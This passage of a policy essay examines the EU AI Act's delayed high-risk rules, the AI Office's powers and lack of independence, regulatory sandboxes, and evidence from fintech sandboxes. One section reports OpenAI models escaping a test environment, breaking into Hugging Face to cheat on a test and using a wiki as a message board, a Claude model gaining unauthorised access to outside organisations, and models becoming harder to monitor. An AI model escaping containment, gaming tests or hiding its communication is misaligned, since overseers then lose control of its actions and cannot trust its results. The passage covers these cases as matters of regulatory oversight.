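| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some systems the delay could be permanent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect must comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. In November 2027, a company could start selling a tool for screening job applicants, leave it largely unchanged and never have to meet the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

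The main official reason was that technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" means for its product. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 (Marcelin, 2026, *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing for the European Parliament). They published the first one in October 2026. Under the old date, companies would have had to comply in August, before any standard was finished.

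The Commission could instead have used Article 41 of the AI Act, which allows it to write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. That would have taken expert staff, and the result might have been worse than a proper standard, but it would have dealt with the legal uncertainty without suspending the protections.

The second reason was competitiveness. The Commission presented the bill as part of a drive to simplify EU law and help European companies compete, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the bill's aim as reducing the regulatory burden. Late standards justify a delay only until the standards are ready, but a wish to cut costs would justify one even after that, so the two reasons support different end dates.

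In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about postponing core protections while AI was developing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed a plan to drop the registration duty for systems that developers had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the registration duty in a simpler form but accepted the delay.

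The Commission had also wanted more control over the timetable. Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. This removed a conflict of interest in which an institution with a mandate to promote AI would have decided when companies had to start obeying the rules. During the negotiations, Parliament also secured a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

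Elected politicians in both bodies agreed to the delay, and they could have done so even if an independent agency had been enforcing the Act. But an independent agency could have said publicly that the delay was too long. The Office could not easily do that, because its own institution had proposed it.

### New powers in the same law

The Omnibus also gave the Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so it generally comes under the Office, while a small company's chatbot that uses the same models comes under a national authority. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI for law enforcement, border control and the courts.

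For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines, including penalties that grow until the company complies. It also receives reports of serious incidents and can recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

Stronger central enforcement also suits large developers, which would rather deal with one regulator than 27. The Omnibus strengthened the promotion of innovation too. It allows the Office to run a regulatory sandbox and adds "small mid-caps" (companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized) to the businesses that the Act's first article singles out for innovation support, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

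### The first enforcement test

In July 2026, shortly before the new powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

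The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These requests went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the Office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

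The Office had usually relied on informal talks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls its supervision before August "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so this is a view from the regulated side. After the incidents, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

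More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this. The Commission would not say when it received the report, which matters because a late report could itself break the Act. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

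By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

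Both companies have replied. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the formal requests produced much more information than the voluntary documents did.

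The Commission may also lack the legal power to act. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The exemption should be weaker for a model that a company was already selling. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules apply to the public version of a model but not to the testing period, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

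So far the Office has been slower than Ofcom, which opened its investigation of X a week after first contacting the company about Grok. But the Office's powers were only weeks old, and its legal position is less certain. There is no sign that the promotional task caused the delay.

This case is also a poor test of the Office's task of promoting AI in Europe, because both companies are American. A fine for OpenAI would not harm a European developer, but a recall would harm the many European companies that have built products on Claude or GPT. Cornelißen advises German project managers to list the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk, unlikely but serious for products that rely on agents. The promotional task is therefore more likely to influence the choice of penalty than the decision to investigate. An investigation of Mistral, the French developer, would put promotion and enforcement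 in more direct conflict.

### Independence for national authorities only

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Member states must also give them enough money and qualified staff, but neither requirement applies to the Office.

The standard of independence for national authorities is not especially high. EU data protection law requires privacy regulators to act with "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions from anybody. Article 70 of the AI Act has no such ban, so a government could probably give the work to an agency close to a minister.

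The Office has some safeguards of its own. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which should make it harder for France to shield Mistral. The Scientific Panel can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts. The Commission has also fined Google billions of euros under competition law, so a political executive can be a tough enforcer. But a separate department handled those cases, and promoting digital technology was not part of its job.

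None of this protects the Office from the Commission's own priorities. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission is renewing its push for a global AI agreement after failing to persuade President Trump, and Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She is also responsible for enforcement against two of America's leading AI companies. If a large fine threatened the negotiations, the same commissioners would have to weigh one against the other, and they could delay the fine without giving a reason. This is one argument for an independent European agency.

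This difference matters more now that the Omnibus has given the Office sole responsibility for AI systems on the largest platforms. National authorities, which Article 70 covers, would otherwise have supervised many of them. The change could still make supervision stricter, because an authority in the country where a platform has its European headquarters has local jobs to consider, as the more lenient state bank supervisors did in the United States.

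## Sandboxes and other innovation duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires national authorities to be impartial, but it also gives them an innovation mandate. Chapter VI (Articles 57 to 63) sets out the "measures to support innovation" listed in Article 1. The main measure requires every member state to set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. A "competent authority" has to run the sandbox, which means one of the bodies that enforce the Act or oversee its outside assessors.

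Article 57 gives sandboxes five aims: legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, learning by regulators, and faster access to the EU market. Protection is not a separate aim, although legal certainty is supposed to help firms comply, and another paragraph requires officials to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) describes the EU's objective as both fostering innovation and helping with compliance.

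The most strongly worded duty requires authorities to use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. They must stay within the law, and any significant risk must lead to adequate mitigation. This makes supporting innovation close to a secondary objective. An official has to insist on a remedy if a firm's product could seriously harm people, but should lean towards the firm when the risk is smaller and the law leaves room for judgment.

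### A hiring tool goes through a sandbox

Suppose a company with 20 employees and annual sales of €4 million has built a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, and the company isn't sure how to show that its tool treats applicants fairly. It applies to its national sandbox in January 2028, a month after the high-risk rules for such tools take effect.

Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the authority should answer applicants within three months and charge small companies nothing except any exceptional costs. The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Under their preamble, which appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), officials should choose among applicants by considering what legal problem a project raises, how much regulators could learn from it, how new the system is and whether it would benefit the public.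 Public benefit can include a contribution to competitiveness.

A routine hiring tool might not be admitted to the sandbox. The company's best argument for admission is its new method for detecting bias, because officials can count better safeguards as innovation. If they reject the application, the company can appeal.

If they accept it, the company and the authority agree a sandbox plan, which sets out the company's aims, the safeguards and the help officials will give. The data protection authority also takes part, because CVs contain personal data.

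The company first tests the tool on made-up CVs. Officials notice that it gives lower scores to people with career gaps, which could put many mothers at a disadvantage, so the company changes the tool. If nobody could find an effective remedy for a significant risk, the authority could suspend the tests or the company's participation, and would have to inform the AI Office.

An employer then tries the tool on real vacancies. Since the 2026 Omnibus, the sandbox plan has to include the plan for such a test, so the company doesn't need a separate procedure.

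At the end of a company's time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what the tests found and what both sides learned. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. The company can use these documents in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

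The company itself carries out this check on its hiring tool. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, deal mainly with biometric systems and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exit report will therefore matter most if an official investigates the tool after its launch. That official must take the report "positively into account", aiming to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

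But according to the preamble, leaving a sandbox with an exit report does not give a company approval to sell its system or a presumption that the system complies. Following an official European standard does give it that presumption, so a finished standard could be more valuable to the company than months in a sandbox.

### What the sandbox relaxes

| Rule | Position inside a sandbox |
|---|---|
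| Fines under the AI Act | None, if the company keeps to the plan and terms and follows official guidance in good faith |
| Fines under other laws, such as data protection | None, if the authority for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance |
| Liability for damage to other people | Unchanged |
| Authorities' powers to supervise, correct and suspend | Unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk systems on sale | Unchanged |
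| Six-month limit on real-world tests, renewable once | The authority may waive it |
| Special protection in those tests for people vulnerable through age or disability | The authority may waive it |

The last two rows come from Article 76, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act reproduces. The authority can waive the safeguard written specifically for vulnerable people, which is surprising in a scheme that is supposed to offer closer supervision. Other safeguards still apply to them.

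The protection from fines is less generous than it looks. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. For example, a company testing its tool on made-up CVs has few duties under the Act that it could be fined for breaking.

The possible fine is also small for a small company. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. For the company with €4 million in sales, that is €120,000. A claim from rejected applicants could cost more, and the sandbox does not protect against such claims.

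It is less clear whether the exemption still applies after the company leaves the sandbox, because Article 57 does not state when it ends. Suppose officials approved the company's method of testing for bias, the company launched the tool without changing the method, and a court later found the method inadequate. The company could argue that it had followed guidance in good faith and should not be fined. An authority could reply that the exemption covers experiments in the sandbox and not later sales.

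The AI Act's sandboxes mostly waive penalties while leaving the rules in force, but other sandboxes may go further. On 4 December 2026 member states agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, which can give firms temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are set out in a non-binding recommendation. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission's proposal for it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

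### Reusing personal data

The company probably has thousands of old job applications that would be more useful than made-up CVs. EU data protection law still applies in a sandbox, but Article 59 lets an organisation reuse some personal data that it lawfully collected for another purpose (WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024)).

The exception covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, and public administration. The developer may use the data only if it needs them to meet the Act's high-risk requirements and anonymous or synthetic data would not work. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, restrict access, monitor the risks to the people concerned and delete the data when participation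 ends. It may not use the processing to make decisions about those people. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

A hospital's tool for detecting disease could qualify, but a commercial hiring tool almost certainly could not. A tool for recruiting civil servants might qualify as a way to improve public administration. The company in the example would need another legal basis for using the old applications, such as the applicants' consent.

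The Omnibus helps with one part of this problem, inside or outside a sandbox. Its new Article 4a allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Developers of high-risk systems already had a similar permission, which lawmakers have extended to other developers and to organisations that use AI. The change supports both innovation and protection from discrimination, though the applicants bear the risk of a leak.

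### Real-world tests outside a sandbox

The company could also test its tool with an employer outside the sandbox, under Article 60. It would send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products on the market, and register the test. If the authority did not answer within 30 days, the test would count as approved, unless national law rules this out.

This deadline matters more than most of the language about innovation. If an authority had too few staff to read the plans, companies' tests would go ahead unexamined rather than be delayed.

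Several conditions protect the people in the test. The test can normally last no more than six months and can be extended once by the same length. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer has to report serious incidents and then fix the problem or stop the test. The authority can inspect without warning, and the developer remains liable for any damage.

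Article 61 requires participants' informed consent. Before the test, they must be told its purpose, its expected length, their rights and how to ask for the AI system's decisions to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their data deleted. Police forces may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the people involved.

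Consent is weak protection in hiring. Someone who badly wants a job may agree to the test for fear of seeming difficult, even if the employer promises that refusing will make no difference. The authority could reduce this pressure by insisting that recruiters never learn who refused, but Article 61 doesn't specifically require this.

The Omnibus allowed these tests for more kinds of AI. Article 60 previously covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft, trains and some other products that have their own safety laws. Those that do must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission.

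Those frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, but the European Parliament and Council left out two: registration of the test, and the ability to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The second omission is understandable, since after a collision nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. It also means that in some of the new tests a mistake could do permanent physical harm, so the quality of the national framework matters more.

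### Help for small and mid-sized companies

Article 62 requires member states to give small companies priority in national sandboxes if they have an office or branch in the EU. Member states must also offer small companies training and advice, and help them join the committees that write technical standards. Notified bodies' fees must reflect a company's size. The AI Office must provide standard templates and a single information platform.

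Like the ICO's privacy-notice tool, most of this carries little risk, but it takes staff time that an authority with only a few AI specialists may not be able to spare.

Developers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and so on. Article 63 originally let only the smallest companies meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended the option to all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked companies. These companies still have to meet the other requirements for high-risk systems in full.

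The Omnibus gives mid-sized companies priority access only to a sandbox run by the AI Office. It did not change Article 62, which governs priority in national sandboxes, so a mid-sized company can apply to a national sandbox but has no priority over larger rivals. This access is narrower than some summaries suggest, including Lewis Silkin's, which reports that priority access now extends to mid-sized companies.

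Mid-sized companies gained more from lower fines. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules are capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the lower cap now applies to these companies instead of the higher one. A company with a turnover of €100 million used to risk up to €15 million and now risks up to €3 million. The change also covers companies that don't use a sandbox.

### One sandbox, or perhaps two

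Few companies can use any of these schemes yet. In August 2025, Ahern found one AI sandbox operating in the 27 member states, in Spain. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). These figures leave one country unaccounted for. Nine months later there was still only one operating sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

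artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* also counts Denmark's as operational, so the total may depend on what counts as an AI Act sandbox. Others may have opened since May. The AI Office has to publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should eventually settle the question.

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, published compliance guidelines based on the experience. Companies outside the sandbox could use the guidelines too.

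The Omnibus moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Commission was partly responsible for the delay, because it published draft rules for sandboxes only in December 2025 and adopted the final version more than three months after the original deadline. Countries that wanted to be on time had to design their schemes and hire staff without knowing the common rules.

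Under the new timetable, if a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to accept an applicant, a company with a hiring tool would get its answer on 2 November 2027, a month before the high-risk rules for such tools start. Tools already on sale when the rules start are exempt, so the company could do better by skipping the sandbox and launching in November. A more careful company that spent the winter testing would have to meet every requirement.

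Companies could also choose the least strict sandbox, Marcelin warns, because some authorities will have more resources than others. Participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU, which makes a lenient one more attractive. American banks had a similar choice of supervisors before 2008. The common selection criteria and templates in the Commission's new rules should narrow the differences, but they can't ensure that every authority has equally good staff.

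The Omnibus allows the AI Office to run its own sandbox but does not require it to. The Commission's proposal planned for a start in 2028, according to CMS, but the final law sets no date. The sandbox would cover only the AI systems that the Office supervises. Small and mid-sized companies would have priority, but few of them develop their own general-purpose models, and hardly any run a very large platform. Unless the Office finds enough eligible smaller companies, the sandbox's main users could be the big developers that the Office also supervises.

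### Judging a company after advising it

Suppose a rejected applicant complains in 2030 that the hiring tool discriminates against older people. The authority that ran the sandbox may have to investigate, and the official in charge may be the one who told the company that its bias tests were good enough. That official would have to admit that the advice was wrong in order to find a breach.

The law makes this awkward position quite likely, because Article 76 gives market surveillance authorities a supervisory role in sandbox tests, and the same authorities investigate products after launch. Even without corruption, the earlier advice can affect an investigation, because an official who spent months helping a company solve its problems will tend to see the next problem as solvable too.

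There is still a good case for combining the jobs. The adviser knows how the tool works and where it went wrong before, so an investigation could be quicker and better informed. The exemption from fines is also partly a matter of fairness, since a government should not punish a company for following official advice. Companies would also tell officials very little if they expected everything they said to be used against them.

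The Act provides several safeguards. The authority keeps all its powers, including the power to order changes to a tool it helped develop. The exit report creates no presumption of compliance, so an investigator can reach a different conclusion. Data protection authorities supervise the use of personal data, so officials with a different mandate are also involved. Article 70 requires national authorities to act impartially. They must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or extracts from those reports, covering incidents and lessons learned.

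Chapter VI does not prevent an official who advised a company from handling a later complaint about it, or set a minimum period between advising a company and investigating it. A country could introduce such rules itself, though a small authority might not have a second specialist.

The secrecy of exit reports is a bigger weakness. The public can see one only if both the company and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to see one. If an authority approved a poor test and later cleared the tool, outsiders might have no way to compare the two decisions. Companies have real trade secrets to protect, but lawmakers could have required a public version that leaves them out.

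People affected by the tools have little part in the process. In the hiring example, the company would tell officials which rules were too expensive, but the applicants might not know that the sandbox existed. The new rules encourage authorities to involve civil society groups "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. Who takes part matters beyond individual projects because the annual reports can recommend changes to the Act. *Testbed Europe* argues that the Act's system of experiments determines "whose knowledge counts" and who bears the uncertainty of new technology.

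The Commission and the board of national representatives are supposed to evaluate the sandboxes. They may have an independent body do this, but nothing requires them to. If the AI Office opens its own sandbox, the Commission could be evaluating one run by its own department.

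## What regulatory sandboxes have achieved

AI sandboxes are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term results, so the best evidence comes from finance. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox, for financial technology companies, and more than 50 countries have since copied the idea. A company tests its product on a limited number of customers for about six months. An FCA case officer explains the rules and helps with the paperwork for a permanent licence. The FCA looks for genuine innovations that would benefit consumers and need its help. By July 2019, 375 companies had applied and the FCA had accepted 118.

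### More money for start-ups

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020, later revised) tested whether the sandbox helped companies raise money. Companies entered in five groups, so the study could fairly compare earlier entrants with later ones. If company A entered in June 2017 and company B in July 2018, for example, only A had entered the sandbox during the year in between. If A's funding grew faster than B's that year, the sandbox may be the reason. B is a better comparison than an ordinary start-up because the FCA also thought it good enough to admit.

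In simplified form, the calculation is:

log(1 + capital raised) = β × entered + company effect + quarter effect + error

"Entered" is 0 before a company joins the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect them all, such as an investment boom. β is the estimated effect of the sandbox after removing both. Cornelli and colleagues used data on 56 companies from 2014 to mid-2019 and estimated that entry raised a company's capital by about 15%, or $700,000, over the next two years. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%.

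The 15% figure is less reliable than the rise in the chance of funding. Companies raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and with so many zeros, the percentage this formula produces depends partly on whether researchers record the money in dollars or millions of dollars. The direction of the result is more certain, because methods designed for data with many zeros also showed a positive effect.

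Cornelli and colleagues also compared 54 sandbox companies with 158 similar fintechs that never entered, and again found an increase in funding of about 15%. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox companies were still in business, against 60% of the others. The survival gap is weaker evidence than the funding result because survival, unlike funding, can't be compared before and after a company entered the sandbox. The FCA had picked companies it considered promising, which might have lasted longer anyway.

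Companies outside the sandbox may have benefited too. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of such positive externalities. This partly answers the complaint that sandboxes let regulators pick winners at everybody else's expense.

These figures don't measure whether customers were better off. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability. A lender that raised more money and survived longer because it overcharged its customers would count as a success in their study.

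### Reassurance or riskwashing

The funding increase was larger for young companies. It was also larger for money from foreign investors and from investors who had not backed the company before. These investors probably knew least about the company, so they had most reason to value a regulator's attention. The increase was only about half as large for companies whose chief executive had a background in law or financial regulation, which suggests that the case officers' advice also helped.

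Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, criticise the FCA's sandbox as "riskwashing", a term they model on greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product by making it seem safer through checks that only superficially or narrowly resemble a real risk assessment.

Critics point to three weaknesses in the design of regulatory sandboxes. A trial with a few carefully chosen customers can't show what would happen if millions of people used the product. The regulator and the company talk in private, so outsiders hear a selective account of the risks. And officials help shape the product during the trial, so they are no longer independent when they judge it at the end.

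Brown and Piroska worked from public documents because the FCA's sandbox team would not answer their detailed questions. They did not identify a product that the sandbox made look safe and that later harmed people. The FCA required safeguards during trials, including extra capital, simulated attacks on companies' systems and review of automated advice by a human adviser. Companies also had to compensate test customers for losses. The charge of riskwashing is more persuasive after a trial, when a company can sell to everyone and still advertise that it went through the sandbox.

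Some evidence of weak consumer protection comes from Canada, where securities regulators ran sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. The legal scholar Doug Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one from traditional markets or had already harmed consumers enough to attract public attention. According to a summary in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), they also kept using the special sandbox rules long after platforms had officially left. If AI regulators behaved the same way, they would catch familiar problems such as misleading advertising but miss the new ones that the trial was meant to find.

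### What supervisors learn

Defenders of sandboxes reply that supervisors see how a product works, and what can go wrong, before it reaches the mass market. This is a serious argument in the case of AI, because some faults appear only in real use. Officials could read every document about a hospital's diagnostic tool and still not know whether tired doctors would stop checking its answers.

Allen doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes that they couldn't learn more easily in other ways. Companies that already obey the rules have no need to apply, and companies that believe the rules don't cover them won't apply either, so regulators see an unrepresentative group. They hear mostly from these companies and may adopt their views. Officials who want "their" companies to succeed may also be slow to share bad news with other regulators. Allen also doubts that generative AI is useful, but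 that part of the case is dated because it relies on errors that models made in 2024. The argument about learning doesn't depend on it.

Allen also cites a 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance, which concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. An advice office can answer many of the same questions for less money and without having to relax any rules.

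The FCA's first review of its sandbox, in 2017, does little to settle what sandboxes have achieved. The FCA reported that companies reached the market faster, found finance more easily and tested more products, but these results mainly benefit the companies. Its evidence for consumer protection was partly that it had worked with companies to design safeguards, which doesn't show whether the safeguards worked.

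### AI sandboxes so far

Spain's sandbox covered 12 high-risk systems and led to compliance guidelines that any company can use. It tested advice more than relaxed rules, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements had not taken effect when it opened in 2025 and still haven't. The authority therefore had no high-risk duties to waive, and there is no high-risk enforcement record to show whether the participants later behaved better than other companies.

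The ICO's sandbox covers any innovative use of personal data, including AI. In 2019 the ICO chose its first ten participants from 64 applicants. It can't suspend data protection law, but it tells participants that it won't take immediate enforcement action over an accidental breach during the project. One early participant, the identity-checking company Onfido, used the sandbox to work on bias in facial recognition. The ICO publishes reports when participants leave, so outsiders can see much of its advice, whereas exit reports under the EU's AI Act are secret by default.

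A 2024 Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to sign agreements that temporarily relax rules or reduce penalties for a company. The first was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 the legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots that drew on the office's research. Among other things, it restricts the sale of users' health information. This is the clearest case of an AI sandbox programme contributing to stricter rules, although the office could have studied the subject without relaxing any rules for ElizaChat. In January 2026 Utah also began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some prescriptions, with doctors checking the early renewals for each class of drug.

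A Texas law in force since January 2026 allows AI trials of up to 36 months. The state's attorney general can't take action against a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived, but the state can't waive the law's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm. Participants must report every quarter on their systems' performance and on consumer feedback, and the state agency that runs the scheme must report to the legislature every year. If the agency publishes enough detail, Texas could produce better evidence on consumers than the British financial sandbox has.

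The UK also has a sandbox for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock, run by the medicines regulator. In its July progress report, the UK government announced funding for several years and promised a clearer route to market "without compromising safety". Hospital records of errors and injuries would be a good way to check that promise.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The British government wants a sandbox that can modify or switch off particular legal requirements for a limited time, under supervision. In *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for evidence on the scheme, which would cover the whole economy and be for AI products "that current regulation hinders". The consultation ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026.

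The government had not decided who would run the Lab. *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2025), a briefing by the law firm RPC, describes two options, a central scheme or one led by individual regulators. A central body could help a product that falls under several regulators, such as a care robot that records its patients. But if another part of government ran the Lab, a regulator could find it harder to refuse a change it opposed.

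The UK government also asked which laws the AI Growth Lab should not be able to relax. It suggested those covering consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property, according to *Respond to the UK government's 'AI growth lab' regulatory sandbox consultation*, a call for members of the campaign group PauseAI to take part. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, wanted to add data protection principles, equality law and environmental standards. It also recommended setting up advice centres and hotlines alongside the Lab to avoid "risk washing".

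If the government protected all of these areas strictly, there might be few rules left to suspend. A law requiring a doctor to approve every prescription, for example, would be both an obstacle to innovation for an AI company and a safety rule for patients. The Lab's effect on the public would depend on how officials classified such rules. A list of protected subjects would not settle this unless Parliament also named the laws that ministers could not suspend.

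Ministers suggested that successful pilots could justify faster powers to make temporary changes permanent without the usual legislative process, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI Growth Lab UK champions AI innovation with regulatory sandbox proposal*. The law could then change for everyone on the basis of, for example, a six-month trial with a few hundred users. The faster route would be easier to defend if an independent body had to publish the trial's results, including any harm, before Parliament voted on the change.

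Relaxing rules may also help AI less than ministers hope. In its *RSS Submission to AI Growth Lab Call for Evidence* (2026), the Royal Statistical Society expected the Lab to make AI only "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt, because bigger obstacles, such as a shortage of skills, would remain.

In June 2026 an MP asked whether the government would publish a response to the consultation. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the evidence would inform further policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a progress report a month later, the government said that powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill would make the Lab possible. The Bill would also strengthen the growth duty, and its powers would cover other products, including pavement delivery robots and crewless ships. The government promised "strong protections", but the report's summary of the Bill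 did not list the protected areas. The Bill was still a proposal in late November.

The first Growth Labs would favour products with the greatest strategic value to the UK, including those that match the priorities of the government's Sovereign AI programme. The FCA chose companies partly for their benefit to consumers, which is a better criterion for a scheme that exposes consumers to risk. The government could also end up relaxing the rules for a company it partly owns through the Sovereign AI Fund.

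### The European recommendation

The European Commission proposed the non-binding recommendation on 9 September 2026, alongside a planned European Innovation Act, and member states agreed on it on 4 December. Its principles are for areas that EU legislation on sandboxes does not yet cover, according to Europalov, so the AI Act's scheme continues as before. The recommendation can't by itself allow a national authority to ignore EU legislation.

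The Brussels Times reports that, under the principles, countries should set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable for damage and how a product moves from trial to market. They should also have procedures to stop an experiment that fails or could cause harm.

The recommendation also encourages cross-border sandboxes, which financial regulators have found difficult. Allen reports that an international network of regulators received 38 applications for cross-border trials in 2020. Nine passed the assessment, and only two companies reached live testing. Each applicant had to satisfy the criteria of every country where it wanted to operate. EU countries with agreed principles might do better, though an AI product could need approval from several kinds of regulator in each country.

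The guidance on collecting and analysing results may be the recommendation's most useful part for protecting customers. Member states and the Commission are also supposed to jointly develop guidance on evaluating sandboxes. But the recommendation also asks countries to keep paperwork low for companies and authorities, which governments could use to justify not tracking what happens to customers.

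### How to measure protection

A study of protection would follow the companies that a sandbox admitted, and similar ones that it rejected, for several years after the trials. The FCA has not published the names of the 257 applicants it had turned down by July 2019, but it could share them with researchers in confidence. The fairest comparison would be between companies just above and just below the bar for admission. A sandbox with more suitable applicants than places could make the comparison fairer still by choosing among them by lottery.

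| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, such as injuries, data leaks or wrongful refusals | Whether the product harmed people | Officials watch sandbox companies closely and may discover more of their mistakes |
| Complaints to the company, an ombudsman or a court | Harm that officials missed | Many victims never complain, or don't know that AI was involved |
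| Later fines and orders | Serious breaches of the rules | Officials may go easy on a company they once advised |

Researchers would need to count customers as well as companies. Suppose an admitted company has 100,000 customers and 20 serious complaints, while a rejected one has 10,000 customers and five complaints. The admitted company's product looks safer, with two complaints per 10,000 customers instead of five. But it has four times as many complaints in total, and it may have grown partly because the sandbox helped it raise money. A regulator should know both the complaint rate and the total before deciding whether the scheme protects the public.

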